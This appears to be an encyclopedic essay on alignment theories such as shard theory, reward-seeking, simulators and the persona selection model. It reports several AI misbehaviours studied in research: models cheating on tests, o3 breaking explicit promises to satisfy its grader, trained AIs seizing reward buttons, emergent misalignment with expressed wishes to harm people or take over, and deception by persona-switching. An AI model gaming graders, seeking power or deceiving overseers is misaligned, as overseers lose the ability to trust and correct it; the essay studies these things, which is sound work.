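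Pope, Turner and colleagues developed this idea across the twelve essays of *Shard Theory* (2022). Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), said the theory focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The theory assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out without specific content, that the brain learns by predicting its own inputs, and that rewards strengthen whatever thoughts and actions led to them.

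Credit assignment is the process of deciding which thoughts and actions to strengthen. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, gives an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system activates, and credit assignment strengthens the preceding thoughts, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship "shard", a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts. It may be strong when the friend calls but inactive while the person fills in a tax form.

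According to shard theory, a person has many shards, which bargain when the person makes plans. Someone who values both friendship and quiet is more likely to choose an evening reading at a friend's house, which satisfies both values, than a loud party, which satisfies the first but conflicts with the second. A shard can also influence a person's choices in ways that preserve it. Someone who cares about their family and foresees that addiction would weaken that care has a reason to avoid the drug, even knowing that it would be intensely rewarding.

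### "Reward is not the optimization target"

This account of drugs has a direct parallel in AI. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that how reinforcement learning works does not imply that a sufficiently clever AI trained this way will want reward itself and seize control of whatever issues it. Many people had expected such an AI to do both. The basic reinforcement learning update, called a policy gradient, changes a network's parameters in proportion to $R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$.

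Suppose a robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of trash or walk past it. Let a single parameter $z$ be the natural log of the odds that it picks up the trash, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $z$ starts at 0. The slope of the log probability with respect to $z$ is then $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If the robot picks up the trash and receives a reward of 1, a step size of 1 raises $z$ to 0.5 and the probability to about 62%. A second rewarded pick-up raises the probability to about 71%.

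Reward is only a multiplier in this calculation. The update strengthens what the robot did, which was to notice trash and grab it, so the robot can become a reliable trash collector without any idea of reward. If it later learns that a button controls its reward, it won't have been reinforced for wanting the button pressed. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it would change the robot's priorities and lead it to collect less trash. Pope added that such an AI might still seek power for another reason, taking control of the button to stop people from changing its values.

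There is a good reply to this in the same mathematics. Averaged over the actions the network might take, the update points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R]$$

A commenter argued that gradient descent searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward, and that if a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, "do what I expect to be rewarded" is a very good way to earn it. Turner answers in his essay that training selects equally strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as much as for seeking reward. This is correct as long as the reward and the task coincide. When the grader makes mistakes, a system that tracks the grader's judgments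 scores higher than one that does the task, so training no longer selects for both equally.

In 2023 Turner also limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which a system learns actions directly from reward instead of using a learned model of the world to plan. He has since given up a supporting argument from 2022, that an AI would learn to care about tasks before it could think about reward, as children care about their friends long before they hear of neuroscience. Language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

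### Turner's diamonds

Turner thought that if training builds values piece by piece, developers should ask which habits of thought each reward strengthens, rather than look for an objective that is safe to maximize. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* applies this approach to an easier version of a problem Soares had used. Soares had said that nobody knew how to build an AI that predictably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamonds, which he chose because they are simple to define. In Turner's story, the AI must end up making lots of diamonds but need not maximize them. The story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, because the only question is whether training can produce a chosen value.

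In Turner's story, developers reward the AI for acquiring diamonds. They do this early in training, while its thinking is still simple, until a diamond shard strongly influences its decisions. As the AI becomes more capable, it realises that losing interest in diamonds would mean fewer diamonds, so it protects that interest. Turner therefore expected the AI to use its growing intelligence to preserve its trained values, whereas Soares expected that growth to destroy them.

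Soares replied that a system trained only around diamonds would be an unintelligent robot rather than an AGI. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* he also argued that its goal would probably be about glittering things, stones cut in particular styles or being near diamonds. Turner asked why the AI would value these instead of diamonds rather than in addition to them. Turner agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly and called this a primary way he expected the plan to go wrong, but he considered it a research question rather than a fatal flaw. They disagree partly about what counts as success. An AI with a dozen goals, one of them diamonds, could pass Turner's test. For human welfare, having the right value among many others might not be enough if the others outweighed it.

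### Objections from genetics and neuroscience

In October 2022, an evolutionary psychologist objected at length to shard theory's claims about people, saying the theory looked like a new version of the blank slate. A 2015 analysis that combined twin studies of 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 0.49, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people. Shared family environment usually had very little effect. Values are heritable too, with political values at about 40%. Heritability also tends to rise with age, whereas shard theory, in which experience gradually takes over from genes, seems to predict that it would fall.

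Pope and Turner replied that they had never denied any of this, and that they roughly guessed the heritability of a typical trait, including values, to be about 50%. Their claim was that the genome has to influence values indirectly, for instance by making some experiences more rewarding. It cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a learned idea such as death, so it cannot wire a fear directly to that idea. Another commenter explained the rise in heritability with age in the same way, saying that people whose built-in rewards differ gradually find the ways of living that suit them.

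This reply reconciles the theory with the twin studies, but it does so by making the theory compatible with almost any level of heritability, and such a theory reveals little about how much the built-in rewards matter. The critic was not fully satisfied, and argued that evolutionary explanations of jealousy or mate choice had proved useful without any account of the wiring.

*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compared the theory with psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a particular cue, but it does not address top-down influences on learning. For example, someone who decides that eating meat is wrong may stop at home and in restaurants at once, without separate rewards in each place. If much of human value learning works like this, values are less tied to particular contexts than the word "shard" suggests.

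### A network in a maze

In 2023, Turner and several colleagues published the best-known experiments inspired by the theory. They studied a small network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout.

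The researchers found eleven channels in the middle of the network that tracked where the cheese was. By changing the activity in those channels, they could partly steer the network towards a location they chose. They also recorded the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting that difference made the network largely ignore the cheese. Later work used the same technique to steer language models.

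Shard theory predicts multiple goals that depend on context, but a bundle of learned habits would look much the same. The network was also tiny and did no explicit planning. The experiments showed that researchers can find and change something goal-like inside a network, but could not test bargaining between shards or whether a reflective system would protect its values.

### When training favours reward-seeking

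Modern language models receive far more reinforcement learning than those available in 2022, and they often cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. Cheating alone does not refute Turner, because a model may take shortcuts without having reward as its goal. It is hard to tell whether a model's goal is to do the task or to please its grader, because both goals produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the task.

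Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

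| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. So reinforcement learning seems to have made this model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to documents. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

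Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner did. Their test covers any model that acts on beliefs about the grader, even if it wants approval only to protect some other goal. Turner's reward optimizer would choose reward if it had to choose between getting reward and completing the task, and the experiments did not test that choice. Still, the results count against the hope that values learned from tasks will crowd out an interest in the grader.

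The result may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Varied training may be one explanation. Turner's 2022 essay already mentions that in a broad curriculum, both mazes and sonnets may strengthen thoughts about reward, while only mazes strengthen a habit specific to mazes. *Physics of RL* turns this into a toy mathematical model in which sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very unlikely at first. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies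 that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrived at a similar description by way of biology. Their mathematics leads to the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

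where $z$ is 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if not, and $w$ is how strongly selection favours that answer. Suppose half of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants, and these have a weight of 0.6 against 0.4 for the rest. The covariance is 0.05 and the average weight 0.5, so guessing rises from 50% to 60% in one round. Nobody has to reward guessing as such. The researchers found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in real language models during training.

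These results don't fully fit either side's 2022 position. Soares argued that many tasks teach the same skills but that no similar pressure shapes goals. If the diversity hypothesis is right, many tasks can also teach the same goal of satisfying the grader. Goals would then be more predictable than Soares supposed, though this goal is not the intended one.

### Which generalizes further?

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) reviewed the wider dispute and agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He replaced it with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs the human brain and its built-in rewards. Ev tests her design in Africa 100,000 years ago, leaves, and later returns to find ice cream, video games and contraceptive pills. She corresponds to a programmer, so the story keeps Pope's comparison between a lifetime and a training run.

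Several writers thought Ev should be fairly pleased. Kaj Sotala had pointed out that people still like sweet food and sex, as their built-in rewards were meant to ensure. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace had argued that humans are numerous, mostly still want children, and may yet spread across the universe. Byrnes replied that whether Ev would be pleased depends on which goals the storyteller gives her. Either way she would be surprised, because people had used their intelligence to create situations she never tested. A programmer may be surprised in the same way, and can less easily tolerate a bad surprise.

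Pope had argued in 2023 that the human leap came from a one-time change, when people began passing on far more of what they learned than other animals do. Language models already absorb human knowledge on that scale, so he expected no second leap. Byrnes considers passing on ideas only one of three ingredients. People also judge which ideas make sense, and they keep building on the ones that survive. In January 2025 he thought public AI models did not do all three by themselves to any significant degree, and noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. AI has since proved such conjectures, but Byrnes expected progress to be easiest in mathematics, because software can check a proof in a way that it can't check a moral theory or a business plan.

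Beren Millidge took the opposite view to Soares, arguing that alignment generalizes further than capabilities because people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. For example, nearly everyone has a firm opinion about whether someone should design a super-plague, though hardly anyone knows how to do it. An AI that learns human preferences could therefore apply them to technology nobody has invented yet. Byrnes accepted that this works if the AI stays motivated to follow those preferences, but doubted that the motivation would survive repeated changes in how the AI understands the world. Developers have an advantage over Ev, who left for 100,000 years, because they can watch and correct their systems. Byrnes expected that advantage to shrink as people let AIs work more independently, and he leaned towards pessimism.

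In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the problem as getting good behaviour to generalize from situations where misbehaviour is harmless to ones where it would be catastrophic. He suggested that developers first make sure an AI isn't faking good behaviour, then study how AIs generalize between harmless situations until they can predict what will happen in dangerous ones. If AI abilities grow gradually, developers can test those predictions on each new system before relying on them. But after a jump as abrupt as the one Soares described, they would have only predictions made for a much weaker AI.

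## Simulators: language models as predictors of many characters

Soares, Pope and Turner were mostly arguing about systems trained by rewarding their actions. But one of the most striking AI systems of the early 2020s, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), was a base model, trained only to predict text. In September 2022, janus's essay *Simulators* argued that alignment researchers didn't yet have a good word for this kind of system.

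### Neither agent nor oracle

Writers on the forum usually sorted advanced AIs into types that Bostrom had described. An agent acts to achieve a goal. An oracle tries to give true answers, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a tool, such as Google Maps, does one particular job.

GPT-3 could imitate all of these but was not reliably any of them. It could plan a crime for a fictional smuggler and just as readily write the part of the officer who catches him. Given a question, it might answer, add more questions, or continue as if the question were the start of a story. janus quoted a user who got a correct answer by telling GPT-3 to simulate a "supersmart version of itself".

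The way a base model produces text helps explain this behaviour. The model reads the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text. After "The detective opened the", the model might give 40% to "door" and 10% to "letter". If the program draws "letter", the rest of the story will probably be about a letter.

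janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern how every situation develops and have no goals, although some of the things they govern, such as people, do. In the same way, the model is a fixed rule for how text continues, and characters with goals can appear in the text. janus called the rule a simulator and anything that appears in its output a simulacrum. One story can contain several simulacra with opposing aims, and they all disappear when the scene ends.

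janus argued that a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows only what one simulacrum got wrong, just as a failed exam reflects on the student who took it and not on the laws of physics. Researchers repeatedly found that changing the prompt, the text a model starts from, brought out abilities that earlier tests had missed. In one of janus's examples, reordering the sample questions in a prompt raised accuracy by up to 30%.

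### Accurate predictions of wrong answers

A base model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to whatever people actually wrote, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 70% of the texts containing a certain question answer it correctly and 30% give the same wrong answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

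measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Predicting 70/30 costs 0.61 nats, which is the lowest possible. Predicting 90/10 costs 0.76, so a model that is right more often than its data gets a worse score. Context changes the best prediction, however. If the preceding text looks like an encyclopaedia, or describes a brilliant speaker, a correct answer is more likely to follow. This is probably why the "supersmart" prompt worked.

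This led janus to the prediction orthogonality thesis, modelled on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. According to janus's thesis, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. A better predictor doesn't necessarily produce cleverer characters, since it must also predict what bad chess players do.

janus also thought that simulacra could outperform everyone in the training data, but the main example was wrong. The essay said that the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions in games and control tasks, had achieved top results after training on random behaviour. A commenter who had run that experiment replied that with only random data, it reached 4% of its performance with expert data.

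### Prediction and power-seeking

If GPT-3 were an agent that wanted to predict text accurately, instrumental convergence would give it reasons to resist shutdown and to make the world's text more predictable. janus argued that its training does nothing to encourage this. During training, the model predicts text that already exists. Nobody samples its output and judges the consequences, so a prediction cannot make the next one easier. In the example above, shifting the prediction from 70/30 to 90/10 raises the expected loss by 0.15 nats and does not reduce the loss on later tokens, even if the favoured answer would usually lead to simpler text.

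Training works differently for a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. janus described one that drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the network was scored on its own pictures, so it could improve its score by leaving hands out. A base model can't avoid difficult passages this way, because it has to predict whatever comes next in the data.

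janus made these claims only about an inner-aligned predictor, meaning one that really does pursue accurate prediction of its training data. Training might instead produce a network with some other goal that also predicts well, and janus left open how anyone would test for that. Simulacra can seek power too, if that is what such a character would do. The essay also left for later what happens when developers train a simulator further with rewards, so its most reassuring argument doesn't cover the assistants that most people now use.

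### Is it really simulating?

In a review comment under the essay, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, called its core thesis wrong. He understood simulation as predicting a system by working out how it develops from one moment to the next, and he doubted that GPT-4 mostly works like this. He cited Yudkowsky's point that the internet probably contains lists of numbers followed by their prime factors. Someone who writes "8633 = 89 × 97" can choose the two primes first and multiply them, but the model is given 8633 first and has to find the factors. Simulating the writer wouldn't help with this, because the writer never factored the number.

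Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, replied that Habryka had misread the claim, which was that the model simulates text. The state of the simulation is everything written so far, and the model supplies the rules by which it changes, without needing to contain a miniature Earth. Habryka asked what such a weak claim predicts, since AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also works through future positions. Steiner answered that AlphaZero is much less flexible. Given the opening of a Magnus Carlsen game, it would still choose the moves that score best, whereas a text predictor would try to play like Carlsen.

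Steiner's reading defends the essay against the factoring example but makes its thesis much less surprising. janus later wrote that *Simulators* "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things". They were still useful to people who thought of GPT-3 as an agent with a goal. Turner credited janus with exposing a "huge miss" in earlier speculation but thought that talk of simulating could give "a false sense of understanding", according to a reply to *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*, a post that had treated the simulator view as undisputed.

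Beth Barnes, one of the MATS mentors in summer 2022, gave examples of that false understanding in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. Some people imagined that they could ask a perfect model to act as a terminal on a particular computer and use it to read that computer's passwords. Barnes objected that the model predicts what would appear in its training data, which may differ from what is true. If a prompt asks for the results of an expensive experiment that nobody has run, the most likely continuation may be results that somebody made up. She doubted that the word "simulator" added much to saying that the model predicts the next token.

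Barnes also expected long simulations to go wrong. In training, each prediction starts from real text, but in use the model continues from its own output, so errors build up. The model might also recognise the text as machine-written and start imitating older models. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, a critique from February 2023, likewise argued that a system can predict text very well and still be very bad at producing plausible text.

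Another of her points, relevant to power-seeking, was that a network can do work at one token that only helps it predict later ones, so it is not entirely short-sighted. A commenter replied that the predictions themselves are still short-sighted, since training scores each one against the real text. That seems right, and janus's argument therefore still holds for base models. Barnes also worried, more speculatively, that a very capable model might predict better by reasoning as an AI that is trying to maximize predictive accuracy. An agent that began as a simulacrum could then become part of how the model makes every prediction.

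### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the essay, having trained it further by reinforcement learning with people's ratings of its answers as the reward. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, at first assumed that ChatGPT had stopped being a simulator and become something like an oracle or a genie. He changed his mind after reading the blogger nostalgebraist's suggestion that ChatGPT still only simulates, but now always plays the same character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. On this view, ChatGPT's statement that it is a language model is true, but it is still part of the role, just as a threat would be if ChatGPT were simulating Darth Vader.

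Alexander thought the character could still be dangerous. An assistant trained to be helpful might want to take over the world to help more people. He wasn't sure that the simulator view gave any insight into alignment beyond what people already had from thinking about agents.

There is a mathematical case for Alexander's reading. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to an answer $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the reward for it. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from the base model, with a weight $\beta$ on the penalty. The best possible result of this training is

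$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

If the reward is the logarithm of the estimated probability that an answer is good, and $\beta = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. The trained model then makes the same predictions as the base model conditioned on the answer being good, and it is still a simulator.

janus pointed out in the comments on *Simulators* that companies didn't train this way. Anthropic had used a weight of about 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. Take two answers that the base model finds equally likely, with estimated chances of being good of 80% and 79%. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model remains almost evenly split between them. At $\beta = 0.001$, it prefers the first by about 290,000 to 1. Real training stops well short of this, but the example shows how small errors in the ratings can come to outweigh everything the model learned from human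 text.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic developed Alexander's reading into a theory that makes predictions. They name janus among several people who had the idea earlier. In their theory, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining on text. Later training, called post-training, then refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the model to give a particular answer should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it.

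This would explain a strange result called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to respond to simple coding requests with insecure code. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Somebody who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely to be malicious, so the training is evidence that the Assistant is malicious too. The result would be hard to understand if training only taught a coding habit.

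Later experiments supported this explanation. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training data explicitly asked for it, because writing it was then no longer a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who studied versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned. They found a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that they could use to increase or reduce the bad behaviour. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. This is strong evidence that, at least in that model, the training had drawn on an existing idea of a bad character.

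Other researchers have checked whether the representations that personas draw on exist before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, using versions of the open model OLMo-3 saved during pretraining. Directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant after three further stages of training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that detectors could read emotional content from the internal activity of both base models and assistants. Both results fit the theory, although a model could keep its old representations and still learn to use them to pursue new goals.

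*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to instil good values from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a multiple-choice test of those values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap small enough to be chance ($p = 0.23$). Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. The simulator account offers a possible explanation, which is that the base models were given plain text with no chat format, so little indicated which character should be answering.

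### Where the Assistant comes from

When companies first trained models to play a helpful AI assistant, the training data contained no real examples of one. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the character was therefore badly underspecified, and that models filled the gaps with whatever people had written about AI, including accounts of earlier chatbots. If so, models may also have drawn on the detailed descriptions of AIs betraying their makers that Alignment Forum members had spent years publishing.

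Hubinger agreed with most of the essay but not with this worry. He guessed that discussion of misaligned AI might shift a model's starting odds between a good and a bad persona by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four. He expected post-training to overwhelm such a small change. janus was more concerned about the influence of earlier chatbots, such as Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat. If developers penalise a new model for mentioning Sydney, it may learn to hide the influence instead of losing it. janus would rather teach the model to acknowledge Sydney and explain how it differs.

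A 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues gives this worry some support. Adding descriptions of AIs behaving badly to a model's pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of AIs behaving well made it behave better. Post-training did not completely remove the effect, as Hubinger's guess would suggest, but the biggest developers use much more post-training than most experiments do.

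### How much the character explains

If the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does, then making the system safe means giving the Assistant good intentions. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model is like a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and plays the Assistant for reasons nobody understands. This second possibility is closer to Yudkowsky's view that an AI's thinking would be alien to people.

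Outside conversations, assistants often still behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued as if the words were part of a computer file. This counts against the idea that a single hidden agent is always in control.

Another of their experiments shows that post-training changes how a model writes the user's lines as well as the Assistant's. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made to continue it, gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and the sides swapped, the model substantially favoured the outcome leading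 to the task it preferred. The base model typically stayed near 50%.

A pure predictor should not assign a higher probability to a coin landing the way the Assistant would like. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced the model's other predictions, or the model itself may have acquired preferences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could deceive people without any of its characters being dishonest. For example, suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, but it could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know about those Olympics, so checking the speaking character for signs of lying would find nothing.

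They expect that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could make the theory less complete, though they hadn't noticed it predicting behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist instead had the impression that the characters were becoming less coherent as models improved. Neither impression was based on measurement, and although Højmark and colleagues did measure o3's growing tendency to side with its grader, their result doesn't settle the matter, because a character who cares about grades could produce the same behaviour.
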